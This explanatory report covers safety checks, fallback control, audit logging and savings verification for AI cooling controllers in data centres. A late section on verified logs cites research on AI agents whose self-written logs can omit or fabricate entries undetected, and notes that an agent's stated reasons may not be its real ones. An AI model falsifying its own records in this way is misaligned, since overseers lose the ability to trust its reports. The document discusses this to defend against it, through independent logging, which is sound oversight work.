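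The engineers found other errors by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old sequence of operations. The old sequence sometimes violated BCOOLER's constraints on actions and its limits on sensor readings. Some of these limits were stricter than the plant needed, and some were in different units from the sensors. A unit mismatch can disable a limit entirely. For example, a Celsius sensor reads about 7 when water reaches 45°F, so a limit of 45 intended as Fahrenheit would never take effect.

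### Why the local check should be different

Google's system and BCOOLER both send their commands through a local control system that applies its own checks. A second copy of the optimiser would be a poor substitute for the local system because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, duplicate systems can share the same design faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault in every identical copy. The established defence is to design the second system differently.

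In a common arrangement called a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over if a monitor detects that the system is approaching the edge of its safe range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable. This is attractive for a data centre because the engineers who maintain the local safeguards do not have to understand a neural network.

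DCVerse trains its control policies in a digital twin and then tests their actions in the same twin, so the test is not an independent check. If the twin overestimates how much heat a dirty heat exchanger can remove, the policies may learn to rely on cooling that isn't available, and the test may approve them. Live data should correct some of these errors over time, and the expert may spot others.

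Even a fully independent check will miss a bad action that stays within the limits. If the chilled water setpoint may be anywhere between 40 and 52°F, a controller can waste energy all night, or keep moving the setpoint up and down, without failing the check.

An inaccurate sensor can also defeat the check. During the BCOOLER trials, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main pipe would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful adaptation, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is really at 47°F but will still pass any check that uses the sensor. Comparing the two readings shows only that they disagree, so an engineer needs a third measurement to find out which is wrong.

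### What safe-learning research can guarantee

Researchers have tried to build protection into the learning process. The simplest method penalises the controller whenever it causes an unsafe condition. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of cooling in a single data hall, points out that the controller must then encounter enough unsafe conditions to learn to avoid them. The study instead starts with imitation learning from existing data, and later corrects each proposed action by the smallest amount needed to keep it safe. Ullah and colleagues report that this combination led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did. However, the correction relies on a thermal model trained only on data from safe operation, so the model has to predict what would happen in unsafe conditions absent from that data.

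Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, prove a stronger result. Their method limits the running total of a cost, which could represent overheating or delays to computing jobs, relative to what the old rules would have incurred. At every step *h*,

$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)J_h^{\dagger}+hb$$

where *J<sub>h</sub>* is the learning controller's total cost so far, *J<sub>h</sub>*<sup>†</sup> is the total that the old rules would have reached under the same conditions, and λ and *b* set the permitted margin. If the old rules would have reached 100 after 50 steps, λ is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the controller's total may not exceed 120.

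The controller cannot measure the old rules' total because those rules are not running the plant. The algorithm therefore limits how far each action may differ from the action the old rules would produce. If the controller stays close to the old rules for a while, the algorithm allows larger differences later.

The proof assumes that engineers know upper bounds on how sharply the plant and the cost respond to changes in conditions and settings. It also assumes that the old rules keep the effect of a disturbance within a known bound. The guarantee still holds if engineers overestimate the plant's sensitivity, though the controller has less freedom, but it no longer applies if they underestimate it. This sensitivity could be difficult to bound in a real cooling plant, because starting or stopping a chiller causes an abrupt change.

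The guarantee also reduces performance. Further learning cannot fully remove this loss, which can be larger when the best policy differs greatly from the old rules. Because the formula covers a running total, it could allow one large temperature spike after a long quiet period, so a plant would still need a separate limit on the temperature itself. Yang and colleagues discuss data centre cooling as a possible use, but they tested the method on carbon-aware computing, where it produced no violations.

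Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that constraints satisfied in theory may fail in practice because the simulation differs from the real system.

### Who holds the switch?

During the BCOOLER trials, the plant's old rules, called the sequence of operations, controlled it by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but these had no effect until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if a bug or a conflict between constraints left it without an action. The research team and Trane could also each turn BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

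Trane had to flip the switch by hand to resume AI control after a manual stop, and apparently after an automatic one too. Luo and colleagues do not explain this rule, but it makes sense because a faulty sensor may still be faulty after the plant has returned to normal. If the controller restarted by itself, it could break the same limit again, and the plant might alternate between two sets of settings. A manual restart also gives someone a chance to investigate. In the trials, the team discovered some data faults only through close monitoring or because BCOOLER had lost control of the plant.

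### Are operators always in control?

Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators are "always in control" and can leave AI mode at any time. This claim about their authority is plausible, but operators who take back control also need a plant that will run safely without the AI.

The old rules must be kept up to date and tested if operators are to fall back on them. In the BCOOLER trials, engineers tuned the sequence of operations beforehand and then alternated daily between it and BCOOLER, so the fallback was used regularly. At a site where a learning controller has been running for two years, nobody may have updated the old rules to include a new chiller, and they might not be tested until an emergency.

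The plant also needs time to respond. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their analysis, so that the effects of one controller would not distort the results of the other. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in mobile robots. A backup controller can guarantee recovery only from a certain range of starting conditions, so it has to take over before the system leaves that range. In a cooling plant, failover at the temperature limit may therefore be too late. If bringing another chiller into service takes ten minutes, the old rules have to take over at least ten minutes before the water would reach the limit.

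Liquid-cooled AI data centres may have much less time. Phaidra says its controller keeps temperatures steadier, so operators can supply warmer water and run the chillers less hard. If that controller failed, the much slower PID loops would have to take over. Suppose the learning controller limits temperature spikes to 1°C, the PID loops would allow 5°C, and the operator has used the difference to run the water 4°C warmer. If the controller fails as a large computing job starts, the temperature could peak 4°C higher than it would have under the same PID loops before the upgrade. The processors would probably slow down to prevent overheating, so lost computing time is more likely than damaged hardware. Operators could reduce the risk by leaving some of the margin unused, but they would give up some of the savings.

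Taking back control also requires someone who can run the plant. IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* (2026) reports that 11% of job postings for data centre technicians and engineers were remote in 2025, up from 6% in 2024. Job postings are only a rough guide to who is on site. A remote engineer can still press an override, but cannot free a stuck valve or compare a suspect sensor with a gauge on the pipe. The people on site may also have had little recent practice. A data centre can test its fallback by returning the plant to the old rules on an ordinary day, with the usual shift on duty.

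## What must be recorded so that an automated change can be traced?

An engineer who has returned a plant to its old rules still has to find out what went wrong while the controller was running it. The evidence comes from an audit trail, a protected record that lets a later reader establish what changed, when, who or what changed it, and on what basis. *Enable AI auditing*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, suggests that agencies record each modification to a system's operation, who made it, under what authority and why, along with the system version. These questions are easy to answer when a person edits a rule, but when software chooses a setpoint, the answers depend on how it reached its decision. The safest way to decide what to record is to go through one cycle of a controller such as BCOOLER and note everything that could have changed the outcome.

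### The record of one decision

| Item in the record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings as the controller received them, with their ages | Whether it acted on a stale or faulty reading |
| Model weights, with the data and code that produced them | Whether a new command came from new conditions or from retraining |
| Configuration file, including values that staff had entered | Whether the limits in force permitted the command |
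| Rejected options and the limit that removed each | Whether a better option existed, or a limit was too tight |
| Random draws | Whether an odd setting was an experiment |
| Command sent and command executed | Whether the controller or the local system chose the final value |
| Energy use and constrained readings afterwards | Whether the prediction was right |
| Account that sent the command, and who had authorised it | Whether the software had permission to act |

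The record must contain the readings as the controller received them, because the building's database may hold different values. When a measurement fails to arrive, BCOOLER uses an earlier one. If the missing value turns up later, the database will contain a number the controller did not have when it made its decision, and an investigator who relies on it will reconstruct a different decision.

In BCOOLER, the configuration file defines the controller's limits, the sensors it may read, the settings it may change and by what step size, and the objective it optimises. An edit to this file can therefore change how the controller behaves without any change to the model.

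A complete list of rejected options would be harder to produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers of AI agents to log rejected plans, which is practical for an agent that considers only a few. BCOOLER applies its action constraints while assembling combinations, so most of the roughly 10 million possibilities never become complete candidates. The software could instead count how many partial combinations each action constraint removed and how many complete candidates failed each limit on later readings. Luo and colleagues discovered some conflicts between constraints only when no candidate survived. A running count might have shown the number of surviving candidates falling before that point.

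The log must record both the setting the controller requested and the setting actually applied, because the building management system may alter the command. If the controller requests 42°F and the building management system raises this to 44°F, a log of requests alone would give the wrong setting, and a model trained on it would learn to associate the results with a temperature that was never applied. It is also hard to attribute a result to a single command. BCOOLER predicts 15 minutes ahead but acts every five, so the outcome it compares with one prediction also reflects the next two commands.

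The software's authority to change the plant depends on both the account through which it sends commands and the decision to let those commands take effect. An operator usually makes that decision by flipping a switch, so every handover of control needs its own log entry. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging also includes human interventions among the events that should trigger a log entry.

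An AI agent's permission can change in the middle of a task. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a working draft for an internet standard, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose linking what the user wanted, who delegated the task, what permission was in force, and what the software did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an approval should also cover the details of the action. When a person clicks "approve" in an agent's chat window, the only record is an entry written by the agent's own software. A permission that specifies the chiller and the 47°F setpoint, held by a separate authorisation system, would be stronger evidence. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in another current internet draft include the requested action but not its details.

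### Replay

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the system to reproduce its decision. If the replay produces the same command, the investigator knows that the readings, model and limits together account for it, and can then change them one at a time. Running Wednesday's readings through Tuesday's model, for example, would show whether overnight retraining caused Wednesday's warmer water.

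The operator has to keep the model's weights as well as its training data, because BCOOLER's training involves randomness and a second run on the same data would produce a slightly different model. The training data is still needed to find out how the model came to behave as it did. It also needs a version number, because engineers clean it. Luo and colleagues, for example, recalculated some faulty values and dropped others.

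The operator must also record how BCOOLER's random choices were generated. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Recording one seed per cycle would let an auditor reproduce BCOOLER's list of candidates, its decision whether to explore and any exploratory draw, provided that the operator has kept the exact software.

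Without the seed, an auditor can replay an ordinary decision only approximately, because the software would generate a different set of candidates and the best of them might not be the same. An exploratory action cannot be replayed at all. In the worked decision earlier, the formula gave candidate C a 57% chance and candidate A a 43% chance. An auditor could confirm those odds from a log that lacks only the draw, but either choice would be consistent with them. With tens of thousands of candidates, almost any permitted command would be consistent with the odds, so an operator could explain away a strange setting as an experiment. The software should also log the seed before the cycle begins, so that no one can search afterwards for a seed that produces the command in question.

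Replay can also fail when a different processor or an updated numerical library rounds numbers differently, because a tiny difference can change which candidate wins if two almost tie. Operators can find such problems early by replaying a sample of decisions each month while the original equipment is still in use. AI agents are harder to replay when the operator rents the language model from a provider. The operator can keep everything the agent read and did, but it does not have the model's weights and may be unable to rerun the agent once the provider withdraws that version.

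### How much to store

Each day, a plant the size of a BCOOLER site makes 288 decisions, about 14 of them exploratory, and gets one new model. The following estimates assume four bytes per number. They also assume about 840,000 weights in each of the ten networks, calculated from the layer sizes that Luo and colleagues published.

| Item | Numbers per day | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings used (50 per decision) | 14,400 | 0.06 MB |
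| Commanded values (12 per decision) | 3,456 | 0.01 MB |
| Model weights | about 8.4 million | 34 MB |
| Every network's predictions for every candidate | about 7.2 billion | 29 GB |

The last row assumes 100,000 candidates in each cycle, with 25 predictions from each of ten networks for each candidate. Logging every prediction would take about 10.5 terabytes a year. Storing enough for replay would take about 12 gigabytes, nearly all of it model weights, and the investigator could regenerate the predictions when needed.

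Ten terabytes fits on a single modern hard disk, so cost is a weak argument against full logging at one plant. Full logging also keeps the predictions readable after the software that made them has stopped working. But seven billion numbers a day are of little use to an engineer who wants to know why the water was warm.

A reasonable compromise is to store the replay record for every cycle, the predictions for the chosen action and the ten best alternatives, and a count of the options that each of the 83 constraints removed. The predictions and counts would add less than four megabytes a day, even with predictions from all ten networks. Auditors could then answer most questions without a replay and use replay for disputed cases.

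Systems that act more often need more records. Google's server-floor controller, which acts every 30 seconds, would generate ten times as many log entries as one that acts every five minutes. It also updates its model at irregular times, so the operator would have to save a copy of the model after each update instead of once a night.

### When 47°F meets a 45°F limit

A log that records a setpoint but not the reason for it can mislead. In the BCOOLER trials, for example, the controller set one chiller to 47°F because the chiller's internal sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied.

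An auditor with only a list of setpoints would compare 47 with 45 and report a breach. To see that the controller had kept to the limit, the auditor would also need the full text of the constraint, which specifies a different sensor, and that sensor's reading. The auditor could just as easily approve a chiller setpoint of 45°F, which looks right in the list but would have produced a reading of 43°F in the main pipe. That is colder than the limit required and would probably have wasted energy.

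Luo and colleagues do not report which of the two sensors was wrong or how BCOOLER responded to the recalibration at one of their sites. The following is therefore an inference about what could happen if a technician corrected the faulty sensor while the setpoint stayed at 47°F.

| | Chiller sensor had read 2°F too high | Main sensor had read 2°F too low |
|---|---|---|
| Main reading before the correction | 45°F | 45°F |
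| True water temperature before | 45°F | 47°F |
| Main reading after the correction | 47°F | 47°F |
| True water temperature after | 47°F | 47°F |

In both cases, the main reading jumps from 45 to 47°F and breaks the limit, although the model, the limit and the setpoint are unchanged. If the chiller sensor was at fault, the correction made the water warmer. If the main sensor was at fault, the water was already too warm and the correction only revealed it. The controller's log would look much the same either way, so an investigator would need the maintenance record, which should state which sensor the technician adjusted, when and by how much. A drop in the chiller's power use would also suggest that the chiller sensor was at fault, because producing warmer water takes less energy.

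Retraining might correct the controller's prediction only slowly. If the model had learned from 60 days of data before the recalibration, the first day afterwards would supply less than 2% of its examples. If the breach exceeded the permitted tolerance, the automatic return to the old rules would probably end the episode sooner.

### Which command did the plant obey?

Even an accurate log of the controller's commands can fail to show what the plant was doing, because other programs and people write to the same setpoints. The BACnet standard for building equipment resolves these conflicts with priority levels. According to the OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard*, each commandable value has 16 slots, from 1, the highest priority, for manual life-safety commands, to 16, the lowest. The equipment uses the value in the highest-priority filled slot, or a default if all the slots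 are empty.

Suppose a learning controller writes a chiller setpoint to slot 12 every five minutes. At 09:30 a technician writes 44°F to slot 8, and the chiller holds 44°F while the controller keeps writing other values to no effect. When the technician clears slot 8 at 14:00, the setpoint jumps to 46°F, which the controller last wrote at 13:56, although nobody wrote a new setpoint at 14:00.

BACnet can record both times. The Last_Command_Time property would show 14:00. ASHRAE (2020), the engineering society that publishes the standard, specifies that this property gives the time of the release, not of the earlier command that then takes effect. A second property, Command_Time_Array, keeps a time for each slot and would show 13:56. An investigator who had only Last_Command_Time might look for a 14:00 command that the controller never issued.

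A related property, Value_Source, identifies the device or object that supplied the current value, and a companion array records the source for each slot. When the default applies, the source is "None" (ASHRAE, 2024). An investigator can use these entries to find the right machine, but they contain no model version. If the controller sends its commands through a gateway, the entries may identify only the gateway.

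The entries also describe only the latest command in each slot. A controller that writes every five minutes overwrites its previous entry 288 times a day, so another system has to copy the entries into a permanent history. BACnet devices can report changes as they occur, but they report continuous values such as temperature only when the change exceeds a chosen increment. With an increment of 0.5°F, a setpoint that moved back and forth by 0.3°F all night would trigger no reports.

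The standard's newer audit features suit this task better. Chipkin's *What the Audit Reporter Object Is* describes a component that sends a notification for each auditable operation on a device and can require the receiving log to acknowledge it. Staff can limit notifications to particular objects or priority levels to keep the volume manageable. If they filter out slot 12, the log will omit all the controller's commands without showing an error, so changes to the filter should also be recorded in the audit trail.

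### Aligning the clocks

An investigator who combines logs from the building, the servers and a controller in the cloud has to put the entries in time order. Small clock errors matter most in liquid-cooled AI clusters. If the cooling responds 10 seconds after a computing job starts and one of the clocks is wrong by 15 seconds, the logs can show the cooling responding before the job started.

Computers commonly align their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. A machine notes the time *t*<sub>1</sub> at which it sends a request. The time server notes when the request arrives, *t*<sub>2</sub>, and when the reply leaves, *t*<sub>3</sub>, and the machine notes when the reply arrives, *t*<sub>4</sub>. The machine then estimates how far its own clock is behind:

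$$\text{offset} = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

If the four times are 0, 2.050, 2.051 and 0.101 seconds, the offset is (2.050 + 1.950) / 2, or two seconds. The method assumes messages take equally long in each direction, so an uneven network delay produces an error. A correction can also set a clock back, which puts later events before earlier ones in the log. Sequence numbers preserve the order within each system, and a record of the corrections lets an investigator adjust the times.

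An investigator cannot tell from timestamps alone whether two entries concern the same action. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every system involved in a task pass on a shared identifier and include it in its own records. Similarly, a cooling controller could attach its cycle number to each command. If the building equipment has no field for this number, the investigator must match entries by value and time, which is less reliable when the controller repeats the same setpoint for hours.

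### How a log reveals tampering

Someone with an interest in the outcome may be able to edit the log. Append-only storage blocks changes and deletions, but it protects the record only as long as the storage works correctly and its administrators are honest. Cryptography can reveal alterations even when it cannot prevent them.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising the actions of AI agents, links log entries into a hash chain. If *r<sub>n</sub>* is the content of entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, the entry's own hash is

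$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, n,\, r_n)$$

If someone changes 47°F to 45°F in entry 140, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 141, so they would have to alter every later entry in the log as well. A deletion leaves a gap in the sequence numbers.

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 140 onwards and produce a chain that passes every check. The operator can detect this by storing the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as with an outside party, and comparing it with the log later. Decisions logged since the last stored hash can still be rewritten undetected, so the number exposed depends on how often the operator stores one. If a controller makes 12 decisions an hour and the operator sends out a hash every hour, up to 12 decisions are exposed at any time.

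To check a simple hash chain, an auditor must work through every entry since the last trusted hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead, with each hash covering the two below it. The logger can then prove that an entry is still present, or that today's log is consistent with an earlier version, by supplying only a few hashes. A cooling controller that makes a decision every five minutes would log 105,120 entries a year, and the proof for any one of them would take about 17 hashes. In benchmarks, the tree handled more than 1,750 events a second, so this load would be very light.

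Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses trees of this kind on a very large scale. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) cites it as proof that the approach is practical, and argues that a blockchain, which needs several machines to agree on each addition, is impractical for a single small device.

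All of these methods protect existing log entries better than new ones. Crosby and Wallach promise only that tampering with entries made before an attack will be detectable. An intruder who takes over the logging software at noon cannot alter that morning's entries undetected, but can record anything from then on.

### What a verified log leaves open

A chain protects only the entries that the software wrote, and the software may have left something out. Zhao proves this limit with a simple argument. Two plants could have identical logs in which every chilled-water setpoint for March is at or below 52°F. The first plant had no higher setpoint, but the second plant's controller also sent a command for 54°F that its software did not log. Both logs pass every check, so nobody can confirm from the log alone that every setpoint was at or below 52°F. A single authentic entry above 52°F would disprove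 that claim.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found that in every one, only the agent's own software wrote the record. People and language models who read such records could name the fault in up to nine out of ten failed runs, but the best readers noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the software's own log detected none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

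In a data centre, the building management system can keep a second log of the controller's commands, which an investigator should compare with the controller's own. A command that appears only in the controller's log may never have arrived, while one that appears only in the building's log may mean that the controller failed to record it or that another program used the same account. A controller that acts every five minutes should leave 288 entries a day, including an entry for any cycle in which it found no permitted action, so a missing entry is easy to notice. AI agents act at irregular intervals, so missing entries in their logs cannot be found this way.

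The second log is useful only if different people control each log. If one administrator can edit both, agreement between them proves little. Retraining may have no second log by default, because it happens on a server that the building's systems don't monitor. The operator could have the storage service that holds the model weights keep its own log of every new version.

Zhao's proofs also assume that independent records are accurate. This is fair for a command passing through a gateway but not for a temperature, because a sensor that reads 2°F too low will put the same error into both logs.

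A log cannot prove that a stated reason was the real one. If an AI agent writes that it raised a setpoint because the weather had turned cooler, the log shows that the agent wrote this, but the explanation is an output of the model, just like the command. With a numerical controller, an investigator can test such an explanation by replaying the decision with a higher outdoor temperature. If the command stays the same, the cooler weather was not decisive. Records of human approval have the same weakness, since they show that someone approved a change but not what that person understood.

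## How can operators tell whether the system's changes are good ones?

Even a complete and accurate audit trail covers only what the plant did. To judge a learning controller, an operator also has to estimate how the plant would have performed under the old rules in the same hours. Nobody can observe that performance, and operators cannot test the old rules later under identical conditions because the weather and computing load will have changed. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) explain in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* that changes in weather and occupancy rule out equivalent test conditions in a building over hours, days or weeks.

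The same difficulty appears in the general formula for energy savings in EVO's *IPMVP Generally Accepted Principles* (2018), part of an international protocol from the Efficiency Valuation Organization:

$$\text{savings} = (\text{baseline energy} - \text{reporting energy}) \pm \text{adjustments}$$

The first two terms are energy use before and after a change. The adjustments account for differences in conditions between the two periods and have to be estimated.

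### Alternating the old and new controllers

Luo and colleagues kept the adjustments small by alternating daily between BCOOLER and the old sequence of operations for about three months at each site. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Because a week has seven days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight. The team also excluded data from the first two hours after each handover.

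The remaining hours still differed in outdoor temperature and building load, so the team sorted them into bands by both and compared the controllers only within the same band. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands where the plant spent more time. The invented figures below show why the bands matter.

| | Old rules | Learning controller | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power in mild hours | 300 kW | 270 kW | 10% |
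| Average power in hot hours | 500 kW | 480 kW | 4% |
| Share of its hours that were mild | 50% | 70% | |
| Average power over all hours | 400 kW | 333 kW | 17% |

In the bottom row, the learning controller appears to save 17%, but much of that comes from milder weather on the days it ran. If both controllers ran for the same number of hours, 60% of all hours were mild, and weighting each weather band by its share of the hours gives a saving of 7.6%.

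Measured this way, BCOOLER saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex. It also kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old rules did. This is good evidence that the system as a whole outperformed conventional control at these two sites. Rawat describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

The tests can't show how much of the saving came from the neural networks rather than the hand-written rules, because the team had no time to test versions with one part removed. BCOOLER also controlled each plant for roughly 45 days using a newly trained model each day, so the 9% saving was measured across a series of models and may not hold for the next one.

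The season also affects the saving. Both tests took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year. BCOOLER saved more when the weather was cool and the load was low, probably because a controller has few choices when machines are running near full capacity. A full year with a hot summer might therefore produce a smaller saving.

Engineers had also tuned the old rules before the tests. Luo and colleagues conclude that BCOOLER would probably save more at an average plant. That is plausible, but some of the extra saving would come from correcting poor rules. For this reason, *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) recommends tuning the existing controls first. Otherwise, a supplier can take credit for savings the operator could have had without buying a learning controller.

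### A test in a working data centre

Comparable evidence comes from a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on stored operating records, without experimenting on the plant. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The team reported energy savings of 14–21% compared with PID loops, and no breach of a safety limit in 2,000 hours of tests.

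The savings at the lower end of that range are more convincing. When the controller ran four units in each room, it saved 14–18% compared with PID control in the same week in May. The figures of 20% and 21% come from comparing late October and November, when the controller ran every unit, with May. The team chose periods with similar server loads, but the temperature of the incoming water could have differed between seasons. In a longer test, the controller ran for 14 days in June and the PID loops ran for the next 14 in July. The controller was more efficient at every level of server load, but testing over two long periods in sequence guards less well against changing conditions than alternating daily.

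These savings also cover only the air-cooling units. In the first room, the units' energy use fell from about 4.3% of the servers' energy use to 3.4%, a saving of 0.9 kW for every 100 kW of servers. The controller saved this energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider. A fan's power varies with the cube of its speed, so a 10% reduction in speed cuts power by 27%. But wider valves can make the pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building use more energy. Zhan and colleagues expect this increase to be marginal, and they designed the controller's reward to discourage wide valve openings, but any increase would not show up in their efficiency measure. If the chillers and pumps used 20 kW per 100 kW of servers, an increase of 5%, or 1 kW, would cancel the saving.

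Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, found that many building studies measure savings over too small an area. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring areas. In their simulated example, a controller lowers the temperature in a quarter of a heated building and appears to save $1.83, or 18%, over five cold days. But heat leaks in from the other rooms and raises their heating costs by $1.21, so the true saving is $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's heating cost. A controller that runs only some of the cooling units in a server room could also shift work to the others, so the operator should meter them all.

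### Verifying savings under a protocol

An operator who pays a supplier according to the energy saved needs to agree with the supplier in advance on how to measure the savings. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) names the EVO protocol and ASHRAE Guideline 14 as the main references. EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, a working draft of the protocol's central document, offers four options, which the U.S. Department of Energy also uses in its guidance. The last column of the table below applies these options to a data centre.

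| Option | Basis of the savings figure | Use for a cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measurement of the key quantity, with estimates for the rest | Fan power measured, running hours estimated |
| B | Measurement of all the energy used by the affected equipment | Meters on every chiller, pump, tower and fan |
| C | The meter for the whole facility | Captures side effects, but server load may hide the saving |
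| D | A simulation calibrated to real data | A new site with no earlier records |

Option B usually suits a cooling controller best because it measures the cooling system separately from the rest of the site. If cooling accounts for a tenth of a site's electricity, a 9% saving on cooling is only 0.9% of the total, and ordinary changes in computing load could easily hide it.

The protocol also covers on/off tests like BCOOLER's and gives a change in control logic as an example of something staff can easily switch off and on. The test periods should cover the normal range of operation, so operators may have to repeat the test in different seasons.

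If the old rules can no longer run the plant, the operator can build a mathematical model of past energy use and use it to estimate how much energy the old rules would have needed under current conditions. Suppose the plant used 500 MWh in a month before the change and 480 MWh in a month after it, when the servers were busier. If the model estimates that the old rules would have needed 530 MWh in the second month, the saving is 50 MWh rather than 20 MWh. The protocol requires separate adjustments for changes that the model does not cover. For example, if a contractor cleaned the chillers in the same month, some of the 50 MWh saving came from the cleaning.

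Modelled baselines seem to exaggerate the savings from new controllers. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* cites a survey of home heating and cooling studies in which savings were consistently higher against a modelled baseline than against real controls. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) also suggests that modelled baselines may cause a systematic overestimate, but does not test this formally. Differences between the buildings and climates studied could explain part of the gap.

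A supplier's percentage saving means little unless the supplier also states the baseline and the boundary. Ullah and colleagues found that research papers often don't specify the baseline and rarely state the boundary. They cite a review in which reported savings from machine learning ranged from 2% to 89%, too wide a range to reflect the quality of the methods alone.

Under the protocol, operators can claim verified savings only for periods in which they followed its procedures, and may not assume that the savings continue. This rule suits learning controllers because the model that produced a saving in March may no longer be running in June.

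### Testing a model before it controls the plant

A live test takes months, so engineers need a quicker way to reject a bad model. Prediction error alone is not a sufficient check, because early versions of BCOOLER's networks predicted energy use well but made almost no use of the settings they were supposed to choose. Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks had learned what each setting does.

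They took a real moment from the records, changed one setting, left everything else alone and looked at how the prediction changed. They then compared this change with the one they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. For instance, running two chillers instead of one used more energy when the building needed 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needed 800. A model that predicts no difference in either case has not learned how chillers work. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

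$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\,\frac{|\text{pred}_{d,r}-\text{actual}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]$$

For each relationship *r* and recorded moment *d*, "pred" is the change the model predicts and "actual" is the change the engineers expect. Dividing by "norm" puts kilowatts and degrees on a common scale. The formula averages the errors over the moments and then over the relationships, so a lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

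This invented example has two relationships, each considered at one moment. Stopping a chiller should cut power by 40 kW, with a norm of 20 kW. Raising a setpoint should warm the supply water by 0.5°F, with a norm of 0.25°F.

| Model | Predicted change in power | Predicted change in temperature | Scaled errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 kW | 0°F | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Y | −24 kW | +0.30°F | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
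| Z | −40 kW | +0.15°F | 0.0 and 1.4 | 0.7 |

The score correctly rejects X, which ignores the settings. It also ranks Z above Y, although Z predicts less than a third of the warming and would be more likely to let the water get too hot. In an average, a good energy prediction can offset a dangerous error, so operators should also set a maximum error for each relationship that affects safety.

Tests that check a model against what engineers already believe will give it a lower score if it finds a real effect that they had missed. They are still valuable for a controller that retrains every night, because a computer can run them each morning without affecting the plant.

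### Running without control

The next step, often called shadow mode, is to connect the controller to live sensors and log the commands it calculates without carrying them out. *LC-Opt*, the simulated benchmark for liquid cooling from researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposes starting with simulation, then testing on a small physical cooling system, then running in shadow mode in a real data centre, and finally allowing supervised control of non-critical equipment.

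In shadow mode, engineers can find commands that would break a limit, crashes caused by missing data, and large differences from the old rules' settings. They can also check the controller's predictions for the settings that were used, but they cannot find out whether the controller's own settings would have worked, because the plant never used them.

The logged commands also show only the first step of a new strategy. BCOOLER mostly evaluates settings close to the current one, and in shadow mode the old rules keep returning the plant to their own settings. If the controller would gradually lower the condenser water from 75°F to 68°F over an afternoon, the shadow log might repeatedly show "74°F", and an engineer could approve that small change without ever seeing the plant at 68°F.

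After the handover to the new controller, operators can keep the old rules calculating commands in the background. Staff can then see when the two disagree most and investigate those hours first. This comparison costs almost nothing, and it can also reveal old rules that no longer suit the plant before anyone needs them as a fallback.

### Detecting drift

A controller that passed all its tests can still get worse as sensors and equipment change. The simplest warning sign is a growing gap between its predictions and later meter readings. Some sensor faults are also easy to detect. When only one chiller is running, all the water in the main supply pipe comes from it, so the chiller's sensor and the pipe's sensor should give about the same reading. Luo and colleagues plotted these pairs of readings and could see them drifting apart.

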